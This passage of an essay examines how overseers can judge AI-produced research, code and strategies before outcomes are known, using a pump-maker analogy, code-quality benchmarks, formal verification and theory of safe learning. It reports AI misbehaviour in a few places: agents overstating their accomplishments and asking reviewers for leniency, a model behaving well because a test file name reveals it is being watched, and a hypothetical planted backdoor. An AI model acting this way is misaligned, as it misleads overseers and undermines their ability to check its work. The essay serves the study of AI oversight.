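A two-hour experiment can be wrong without much harm, and in 40 hours a researcher can run 20 of them and learn from each. Several researchers can start from the same point, make different choices and compare their scores, as the experts and models did in *TasteVal*. A ten-year agenda, like the company's strategy, produces only one result, with no others to compare it to.

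The agenda also determines what counts as success. For the pump maker's researchers, a good experiment makes a seal last longer in salt water. Every experiment could succeed by that standard, and the programme could still be a waste of money if customers switched to pumps without seals. More experiments on seals wouldn't reveal this. *TasteVal* sets the problem in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that it therefore leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving.

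Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a clear metric, such as training speed, and an overseer can run the new method and measure the result. Other research depends on experiments, which the overseer can repeat, or proofs, which the overseer can check step by step. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. An example is an argument about how an AI system that behaves well under supervision would behave if it could escape supervision.

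A research programme usually contains all three. The pump maker can measure how long a seal lasts and can test a theory of why salt water damages it. Deciding whether seals deserve ten years of work requires an argument about technology and customers, which engineers can criticise but can't test this year. Choosing even a clear metric requires an argument that it matters. A planner with an excellent record on measurable work could therefore still make a poor choice of what to measure.

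AI assistance has improved most for work with clear metrics, experiments and proofs. A computer can now check a long formal proof, and AI agents can repeat an experiment overnight. These tools leave more time for conceptual questions, but they don't make anyone better at answering them. Confirming 50 results may also make a reviewer too confident in a programme when none of those results bears on its choice of direction.

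### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues apply this difficulty to a plan for making very capable AI safe, in which each generation of AI systems researches the safety of the next and people check the work. Before releasing a new system, the researchers combine their evidence into one estimate of the chance that it is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are honest and nobody tries to sabotage the work.

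The argument starts with tasks that have no clear criteria for success. Some of these are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes it one. On other tasks, human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Consulting more people helps with random mistakes, because they partly cancel out, but it doesn't help with errors that everyone shares.

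Bowkis and colleagues think safety research depends on several tasks of this kind. One is judging how much an indirect test, such as a set of questions about honesty or a measurement of a model's internal activity, reveals about behaviour that nobody can safely observe. If researchers overestimate how much the test reveals, they can draw a false conclusion from an accurate experiment.

People make such mistakes already, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find. One reason is that training any planner on reviewers' approval does not remove the errors they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. In the paper's example, an AI researcher tests whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can see the name and may behave well because of it. A reviewer could easily correct this, but might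 not think to look at file names.

AI systems can also produce far more research than human reviewers can read closely, and some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to start inventing the measures of safety that later research tries to improve. A flaw in one such measure would then affect every study that used it.

The argument shows that undetected errors are plausible, but not how common they will be. AI research is easier to check in some ways, because an AI system can keep complete records and an overseer can run the same system again with one assumption changed, which is difficult with a human scientist. Epoch AI's reviewers discovered the repeated training runs partly by reading such records. These checks help most with mistakes that leave a trace, and less with a shared misjudgement that nobody regards as a mistake.

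Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could measure this problem. Researchers could give AI systems questions from research projects that finished after the systems' training data ended, and compare the answers with what the projects found. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. Such tests would at least show which kinds of error reviewers tend to miss in cases where the right answer is known.

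### Ten papers that share an assumption

Errors in combining evidence can be dangerous even if every individual study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. They give no figures, so any figures here are invented.

Suppose that the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone reads the papers. A safe system always produces a favourable paper, while a dangerous one produces a favourable paper half the time. Each favourable paper therefore doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, ten of them raise the odds from 1 to 1 to

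2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

which leaves a risk of about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, whether or not the system is safe, and that all ten papers would then come out favourable anyway. A dangerous system would produce ten favourable papers with probability

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

A safe system would still produce these results every time. The probability that the system is dangerous is therefore 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. This is more than 90 times the first estimate, although the ten papers report the same results.

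Even a thousand more papers of the same kind would only lower the risk to about 9%, because the theory could still be false. Testing the theory would help much more. If further work reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1.1%. Using more than one theory would also help. If five papers relied on one theory and five on another, and each theory had an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk would be about 1.6%.

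A perfect record can also be a warning. Suppose that, if the theory is true, a safe system produces a favourable paper 80% of the time and a dangerous system does so 40% of the time. Each favourable paper then doubles the odds that the system is safe. But even a safe system would produce ten favourable papers out of ten only about 11% of the time, whereas all ten are guaranteed if the theory is false. The unbroken run is therefore evidence that the theory is false, and the risk rises to about 34%. One or two unfavourable papers could be reassuring in this case, since they would show that the tests can produce unfavourable results.

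The calculation is easy here because we already know what the papers share. In practice, people have to find out. The AI systems that wrote the papers may be copies of one model, the human reviewers may have the same training, and the whole field may use the same methods. Comparing the papers in pairs isn't enough to find every connection. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can have hidden connections like this.

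These connections can also change. A set of tests might be independent as long as a system can't influence its own training. If a more capable successor learns to influence its training, all the tests designed without considering this possibility could fail at once.

Methods that split a question into parts, such as debate, don't yet solve the problem of judging unfinished research. They work best when the answers to the parts logically determine the answer to the whole. For a research programme, the answer to each part is a probability, and the judge also has to know how the probabilities are related. A reviewer could ask an AI system to choose the few most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but the conclusion would then depend on the system's choice.

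AI assistance could still list the assumptions behind every paper and show which ones recur, which people rarely have time to do. Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The board could ask for a similar diagram before it approved the research on seals. If all ten supporting studies had used the same recipe for artificial sea water, one study with real sea water would be worth more than an eleventh with the recipe. A diagram can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, though, and researchers are least likely to question the assumptions they share.

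### How much science depends on second chances

In 2026, Leike remained optimistic about alignment overall, despite his team's slow progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria. There are good reasons to share some of that optimism. Much useful safety research has measurable results, and AI agents have already found training methods that reduce bad behaviour, including on tests they hadn't seen. People can also start by judging the work of AI researchers of roughly their own ability, rather than that of a vastly superior system, and use the help of each generation to judge the next.

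The history of science supports this hope, up to a point. Scientists have often misjudged ideas, and whole fields have spent years on unproductive ones, but physicists still arrived at quantum mechanics and general relativity. Nobody had to be right about the whole programme in advance, because researchers built on a mistaken idea until its predictions failed and then revised it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but add that a field can also become less reliable for a time.

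This record depends heavily on scientists surviving their mistakes. Suppose a field makes 20 major decisions and gets each one wrong with a probability of 10%. On average it makes two mistakes. If it can correct them, it loses some time and money. If any mistake would be fatal, its chance of getting through all 20 decisions is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

The scientists are equally good in both cases. Past success at correcting errors is therefore weak evidence that a field could manage without corrections.

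Most mistakes in AI safety research are survivable. If a test for dishonesty proves unreliable, researchers can discard it and repeat the work, and AI systems may let them do this in days instead of years. The exception is a mistake that goes uncorrected until a developer relies on it to release a dangerous system. Griffin's argument about the lack of safe and direct feedback concerns mistakes like this. Faster research helps with them only if some safe experiment can expose them in time. Repeating all ten papers would not expose such a mistake if the repetitions relied on the same false theory.

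An overseer can therefore be relaxed about most of a research programme and strict about a few of its conclusions. The pump maker can let its engineers follow a doubtful idea about seals for six months, because the worst likely result is a wasted budget. If the artificial sea water lacks something that real sea water contains, the company will discover the mistake when the first pumps fail in a harbour, and it can replace the seals. It should ask for much better evidence before it fits the new seals to every pump it sells, especially those that keep ships afloat.

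## Judging large codebases before they have been used and changed

The pump maker's service contracts will depend on software that collects readings from every pump, predicts faults, sends out engineers and bills customers. Suppose an AI system writes 400,000 lines of it in a few weeks, and the board has to decide whether to run the business on it.

Unlike the results of a ten-year strategy, the software already exists on the day of the decision. The company can run a copy on last year's readings and watch what it does. But the board wants to know more than whether the software works today, and a program can do well on one line of this table and badly on another.

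| What the board wants to know | Evidence it can get now | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software pass its tests? | The result of running them | The tests may check the wrong things |
| Will it behave well on inputs nobody has tried? | Random inputs, code review, proofs | A rare or planted fault may escape |
| Can programmers still change it safely in three years? | Trial changes, experience with similar code | The company may need a change that nobody expected |

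### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

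The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

The AI systems had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a test written for one fix may reject an equally good one, though METR's maintainers found this in only 1 of the 27 issues they checked.

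Newer models show a similar gap. The data company Snorkel AI runs Senior SWE-Bench, which scores a solution first on whether it works and then on whether it is also well designed. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results from July:

| Model | Works | Works and is well designed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
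| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

A company that chose among these models by the first column would have picked the one that comes last in the second.

When Snorkel AI refreshed the benchmark later that month, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, each with well-designed solutions to 33 tasks, or 34.7% of the total (Snorkel AI, 2026). The newer Claude Fable 5.1 has the same score in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*. The three tied models had only 13 successes in common, but at least one of them succeeded on 55 tasks. A company that ran all three and could always recognise a good solution would therefore have succeeded on about 58% of the tasks, a far larger gain than it would have got from switching between the models.

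Recognising good design takes skilled labour. FrontierCode is another benchmark of whether a change is good enough to accept. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 40 hours of effort per task and help from more than 20 open-source maintainers. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a change scores zero if it fails any item the maintainers marked as essential. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first in October, with 54.6 out of 100 on the hardest tasks.

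### Inputs nobody has tried

Suppose customers can switch 40 settings of the monitoring software on or off. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take 35 years.

Random sampling is much cheaper. If each pump reading has an independent chance *p* of causing an error, the chance that *n* readings in a row cause none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After 3,000 test readings without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate *p* is below about 0.1%. If the pumps send 100,000 readings a day, that still allows about 100 errors a day. The estimate holds only if the test readings resemble the real ones. The method is also useless against a planted fault. For example, a planner could make the software obey anyone who sends a particular 20-character code, which random tests would almost certainly never include.

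Accidental faults are common enough to measure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a written description of a program, with some examples, and hides the full set of tests. The core tests cover behaviour that the description states or shows. Others cover error handling and cases the agent has to infer. In the newest results, from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the core tests at 74% of stages but passed every test of a stage's new features at only 30%.

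Most of these failures are foreseeable, since the agent could have worked out the right behaviour from the description. A more careful reviewer could do the same and then write the missing tests.

### Extending the same code many times

SlopCodeBench mainly measures what happens when agents extend their own code, using 36 problems divided into 196 stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add support for other languages, more complicated search patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that has written assumptions about Python into every part of the tool may have to rewrite most of it.

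On the strictest measure, the program must also pass the tests from all earlier stages. GPT-6 Astra has the best score, passing 32 of the 196 stages, and the older GPT-5.5 passed 29. That is slow progress, but the measure is harsh because an agent that misses one unusual case in the first stage and never corrects it fails every later stage too, even if its code is easy to extend.

Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure the structure of the code separately. They give each function (a named piece of a program) a mass of

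number of independent paths through it × √(number of lines),

and define *erosion* as the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and eight functions with 5 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 200 in total, so erosion is 160/360, or 44%. A programmer who changes the large function has many paths to consider at once.

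Erosion rose during 77% of runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as code from 473 open-source projects and 2.3 times as verbose, meaning it contained more duplicated or wasteful lines. Telling agents to write clean code improved their first version but didn't slow the later decline. Newer models may be writing less verbose code. Verbosity was 16% for GPT-6 Astra and 32% for GPT-5.5, though Astra's erosion was slightly higher.

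Ugly code doesn't necessarily cause later failures. In the 33 tasks of *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), cleaner code made no difference to whether agents finished the job. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work. The table shows how often they completed the new change with all earlier tests still passing.

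| Condition of the agent's own earlier code | Number of tasks | Starting from developers' code | Starting from its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When agents' earlier code already contained a failure, they did much worse building on it than on the developers' code, and they almost never repaired the failure. When their earlier code passed its tests, they did about as well with it as with the developers' code.

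This is encouraging for the pump maker because a company can run tests and refuse to build on code that fails them. But the researchers hid the relevant tests from the agents, and a company would have to write its own first. The study also covered mostly small programs, half of them under 1,744 lines, with only three changes to each.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI versions of the same code that both passed the existing tests, then had an agent make the same further change to each. In most comparisons the agent did worse with the AI version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference, and small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more of it.

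The two studies disagree about whether passing tests is enough, perhaps partly because Patel and colleagues used older models, but both results fit the idea that untested behaviour causes more trouble than untidy code. For example, an AI-written function may accept a blank customer number that the human version rejected, and nobody notices until another part of the program relies on the rejection.

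Agents have more trouble with longer development histories. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take real projects through changes that had originally taken 233 days on average. Most of the 20 models broke previously working code in more than three quarters of the tasks, while two Claude Opus models avoided this in over half. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that scores fell from over 80% on separate tasks to 38% when agents had to keep developing the same software.

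### When people have to take over the code

The company may also want its own programmers to be able to change the software. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, almost all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and others did so without one. New participants then extended the resulting code without AI. Whether the first programmer had used AI made no significant difference to the new participants' speed or the quality of their code.

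The experiment took place in late 2024, when people still wrote much of the program themselves and AI made suggestions. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a later experiment by Balepur and others with coding agents. The agents helped people complete their first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When people had to extend the code without the agents, most of the early advantage disappeared.

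How easy software is to change depends partly on how well the people who work on it understand it. If a pump maker accepts 400,000 lines of code that none of its employees understand, it will depend on AI systems to maintain them, however good the code is.

Today's coding agents are too new for much of their code to be three years old. Records of real projects will eventually help, but researchers will have to interpret them carefully. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that conclusions about how long agent-attributed code lasts depend on how its survival is measured.

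### Reviewing work that is too large to read

A careful person who reads 200 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a year's work, to read the pump maker's software. By then the AI system could have rewritten it several times. One programmer, quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading 20,000 lines at the same speed would take 100 hours.

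An AI reviewer can read everything, but it still has to decide what deserves a person's attention. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that a single pass-or-fail verdict becomes less informative as tasks get longer. The directors need to know which decisions the planner made on their behalf and where to find the evidence.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of help. In one part, AI reviewers had to find 500 small changes that the researchers had made to programs. Each changed program still passed its existing tests but no longer did what its documentation described. For example, a program that should have counted only exact answers as correct might also accept answers with a similar meaning.

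Another part used 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent did. The reviewer saw only what had happened before the objection and had to pick out the decision the user would want to check. In one example, the agent was about to delete saved data while tidying up. The users' later objections thus supplied the correct answers for a test of judging decisions in advance.

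Sun and colleagues also tested a method of organising the evidence. For a codebase, it groups pieces of code by the condition that triggers them, the operation they perform and the result. It then links related groups and shows the reviewer those relevant to the requirements, with references to the original code. The method follows fixed rules, so the reviewer doesn't rely on a summary written by a language model, which could be misleading.

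Organising the evidence improved the results of most of the eight models, often by a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. Even then, no model scored above 0.73 on any measure for the altered programs or above 0.61 for the real sessions. An overseer relying on these reviewers would find many problems but miss many others.

The planner's own account of its work can make reviewers less reliable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, writing mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes agents that skipped the harder parts of a large task and then produced a long list of achievements. When a person asked whether they had followed all the instructions, the agents usually admitted at once that they hadn't. AI reviewers often accepted excuses, such as a claim that the missing part was "future work", and sometimes missed the exact kind of cheating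 they were told to look for.

Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. These are one researcher's observations from unusually difficult tasks, and Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. In the meantime, one easy precaution is for the pump maker to choose the reviewer and write its instructions itself, since agents sometimes asked their own reviewers for lenient reviews. It can also tell the reviewer which kinds of cheating to look for, and tell it to ignore the planner's description of the work.

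### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input, including the 1.1 trillion combinations of settings.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows, which rules out whole classes of fault, such as writing data outside the allotted memory. The proof assumed that the processor worked as described and that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. In 2018, other researchers showed that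 many processors leak data through tiny differences in timing, and the proof did not rule out such leaks.

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason such proofs should be impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever leaks data. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, if someone takes a program that leaks nothing and adds a final line that emails out the customer list, the new program leaks the list only if the original one finishes. A perfect leak detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

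But the pump maker needs a proof about only one program, not a detector that works on every program, and it can require the planner to write that program so that a proof is feasible. The seL4 team, for example, avoided features of C that are hard to reason about. If the planner delivers a program that is too hard to prove correct, the company can send it back, as Christiano suggested for programs that might never stop.

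The labor of proving software correct has been a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the project took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools, or half a working day for each line of C. At the same rate, verifying the pump maker's software would take more than 900 person-years.

AI has made proofs much easier to write. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, so a company can let an AI system make thousands of attempts without trusting it. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm came with a proof checked this way, but success in mathematics doesn't establish how much work it would take to prove a large commercial system correct, which is a different kind of job. If AI cut the labour by a factor of 100, the pump maker's software would still take nine person-years to verify. The company might then verify only the most dangerous parts, such as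 the code that can shut down a pump.

No proof can correct a wrong specification. Suppose the specification requires an alarm whenever a seal is hotter than 90°C. A proof can guarantee that the software raises the alarm every time, but if seals in salt water fail at 70°C, the alarm will always come too late. The flaw is in a single sentence, which an engineer could check more easily than 400,000 lines of code, but only if the engineer knew how salt water affects the seals.

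AI reviewers can help find what a specification leaves out. Sun and colleagues deleted requirements from programs' documentation and asked models to identify choices in the code that the remaining documentation didn't cover. The models found some of them, but a director would still have to say which choice was right.

### What reinstalling the old version can't restore

If the new software malfunctions, the company can often reinstall the previous version within an hour, so most coding mistakes are much less serious than a mistake about closing a factory. Being able to reinstall the old version also allows the company to try the new software on 2% of its pumps before installing it on the rest.

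Reinstalling the old code doesn't restore lost data. Suppose the new software slowly overwrites the pumps' fault histories, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. If nobody notices for 60 days, every remaining backup will contain the damage. Keeping one copy of the old records where the software can't change it would be a cheap precaution.

Leaked secrets are harder to deal with because, although the company can replace a stolen password, it can't make its customer list or pump designs secret again once a rival has a copy. Testing the software on a few pumps won't limit the loss if those pumps connect to a database that holds everyone's records. The trial has to limit what the software can access as well as how many customers use it.

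Other people's systems may also come to depend on the new software. Customers might write programs that read its fault reports, and some of those programs will rely on details the company never promised to keep. For example, the reports might happen to always list the most urgent fault first. If a factory's program shuts down whichever pump is listed first, a harmless-looking correction to the order could stop the wrong pump. Reinstalling the old version can cause the same problem for customers who have adapted to the new one.

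### Trying out future changes

The company can test in advance some of the changes its software may need by year three. It could ask AI agents to make twenty plausible changes to a copy, such as adding a new type of pump, a second currency or a stricter rule on customer data, and count how many broke something. On SlopCodeBench, a stage cost about $1 with Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort and about $8 with Claude Fable 5.1. Even if each change to the company's much larger system cost a hundred times as much, all twenty would cost between about $2,000 and $16,000. The board has no comparable way to test the factory closures.

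Much of the apparent limit on judging codebases in advance comes from the effort that checking takes. With more work, reviewers can write missing tests, read more of the code and verify more components, and AI is reducing the effort required. If the planner is much more capable than the reviewers, it may still hide a fault from them in any part that nobody has verified.

More checking won't reveal needs that nobody has thought of yet. The maker of the pumps' radio chips might go out of business in year three, and the replacement chips might send readings in a format the software can't store. A design that handled all twenty trial changes could still fail to handle this one. The company could probably afford to rewrite that part of the program, but the change would be harder if its customers' safety systems had come to depend on the old readings.

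## Decisions that cannot be undone

The pump maker can rewrite software that works badly, but some mistakes cause damage that can't be repaired. Suppose the monitoring software has ten untested ways to restart a jammed pump, and nobody can tell beforehand which are safe. Nine are harmless, and a few of those save a lot of electricity. The tenth bursts a water main and permanently ruins the customer's plant.

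If one of ten methods for clearing a jam would ruin the plant, software that tries all ten is certain to ruin it, and trying just three carries a 30% risk. But the software can't learn which methods save electricity without trying them. It has a one in ten chance of trying nine without harm, and would then identify the harmful method only by elimination. If that method only wasted an hour, the software could try all ten, lose the hour once, and use the best method for the next 10,000 jams.

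Theories of learning mostly deal with recoverable mistakes, such as a wasted hour. Researchers measure a learner by its *regret*, the reward it misses compared with a benchmark such as the best possible behaviour. The usual goal is for average regret per decision to shrink towards zero, which a learner can achieve after any number of early mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most such algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot. An overseer who approves plans and waits to see how they turn out is also learning by trial and error.

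A more capable learner doesn't necessarily do better. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two worlds that look identical at the start. In one, action A earns a point every turn, while action B leads to a *trap*, a state in which the learner can never earn points again. In the other, A and B are swapped. If the learner chooses A first with probability *q*, its chance of entering the trap is 1 − *q* in the first world and *q* in the second. At least one of these is 50% or more, however intelligent the learner is, because it has to act before it has any evidence of which world it is in.

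A learner that never stops exploring is in even more danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies systems guaranteed to end up doing as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a system has to keep trying everything, because one more attempt might lead to the highest reward for ever. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying the system, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Unless near-perfect reward is available for ever, the system will end up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

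These results describe learners that know nothing about their surroundings. Pump engineers know that a sudden change of flow can burst a pipe, so they would probably rule out the tenth method without trying it.

### Asking someone who knows

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the system consult a mentor, such as the engineer who supervises the pumps. In each situation, the system either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe overall is the product of its chances in each situation, so a system that is 99.9% safe each time has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

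The system can learn from the mentor only if advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be what the mentor would do there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × the distance between *x* and *x*′,

where *L* is a fixed number. In other words, what the mentor would do with a pump at 60°C is nearly as safe for the same pump at 61°C.

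This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and sets which action is safe in each one independently. The mentor's answer about one region then doesn't help the system in any other, so a system that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate.

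The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in ordinary, harmless conditions. The system can then use a standard learning method in familiar situations and ask the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. Over a long enough period, both its extra risk relative to the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approach zero.

Avoiding catastrophe is easy for a system that achieves nothing, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to reward. They compare the system with a mentor who starts from the same point and goes their own way. A system that enters a trap on its first turn is therefore charged with everything the mentor goes on to earn. The system's average regret still approaches zero, but the number of questions it asks over *T* decisions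 can grow as fast as

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)),

where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring the other factors in the bound, a million decisions allow for this many questions:

| Measurements per situation | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 32,000 |
| 10 | About 534,000 |
| 100 | About 934,000 |

A pump may need ten measurements and a business strategy may need far more than a hundred, so the mentor would make nearly every decision. This is a worst case for a system that starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial records would help a lot.

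The system also has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. Spots this close in size normally carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the system has to treat them as dissimilar. It can do that only if its measure of similarity already reflects that threshold.

### When the mentor can't see the trap either

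The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If an engineer has a 30% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, a system that matches the engineer perfectly has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application. Kosoy assumes an advisor who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. A system can learn to outperform such an advisor, but it relies on them completely for safety.

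Asking people what they would do can be safer than asking them to veto bad proposals. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may never take some very dangerous series of actions because it is too complicated and unfamiliar to occur to them. The same mentor might not recognise the danger if someone else proposed those actions.

A board reviewing a planner's strategy can only accept or reject it. No director would think of tying up the company's entire cash reserve in six linked contracts with one supplier, so a system that copied the directors wouldn't do it. But if a planner proposed the contracts one at a time, the directors might well approve all six.

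Kosoy's system acts alone only when it is confident that the advisor might have taken the same action. This protects it from traps that the advisor avoids without understanding them. Like MONA, it rules out any strategy that no advisor would choose.

Without a mentor, a system can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives inaction a score of 0, while acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. In this model, acting is beneficial in familiar conditions, and its results change gradually as conditions become less familiar. A cautious system can then define a trusted region around the familiar conditions, whose size depends on how many decisions it will make. The system acts inside that region unless the evidence so far shows that acting would do harm, and does nothing outside it. Its average regret approaches zero as long as the same mix of conditions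 keeps recurring.

If every situation is very different from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this. Acting might earn a point every time or might be disastrous, and the system has no safe way to find out which. A system that never acts may miss a point every turn, while one that acts once to find out risks losing about as much as it could ever have earned. A board considering a new kind of business that nobody has run is close to this position, unless it can find a smaller version of the business that resembles something it knows.

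### When every mistake is small

In 2021 Christiano proposed studying AI systems in a *low-stakes setting*, where people care only about average performance. If a system starts to behave badly, its developers collect more data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. This assumes that the system can't corrupt its training or seize resources in the meantime.

Under these conditions, Christiano argues, the total loss compared with a system that does what people intend should be at most of the order of

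ρ*k*√*T*.

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* is the lag, in decisions, before the developers can correct the system, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The formula omits a constant factor, which is set to 1 in the following figures.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions worth 1 unit each, and no decision can lose more than 1 unit. If the lag is 10 decisions, the bound is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, or 10% of the total.

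| Lag in decisions | Bound on the loss | Share of the 10,000 units | Decisions needed to bring the bound down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 30% | 90,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

With a lag of 100, the bound equals the total amount at stake, so it guarantees nothing. The system might still do well, but the formula gives no reason to expect that.

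Christiano defines the lag as the time it takes to collect data and retrain, so including the wait for a plan's results extends his definition. He acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that people won't learn for years, and in that case he would settle for a system that does as well as possible by present estimates. If overseers have to wait for outcomes instead, delay alone can remove the guarantee, even when every decision is small and reversible. An irreversible step also removes it by making ρ enormous.

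The bound comes from theory about learning problems simpler than training neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but can't prove it.

A system can do harm even when each of its decisions is low-stakes. Christiano warns that even if every big change has to happen in thousands of small pieces, the situation could still deteriorate because people understand none of the pieces. The pump maker's planner might move a little more of the repair work to its own software each month. Any single month's change would be easy to reverse, but after five years there might be nobody at the company who knows how to run the repairs without the software. Retraining the planner wouldn't prevent this if the directors had given every monthly change a good score.

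### What waiting is worth

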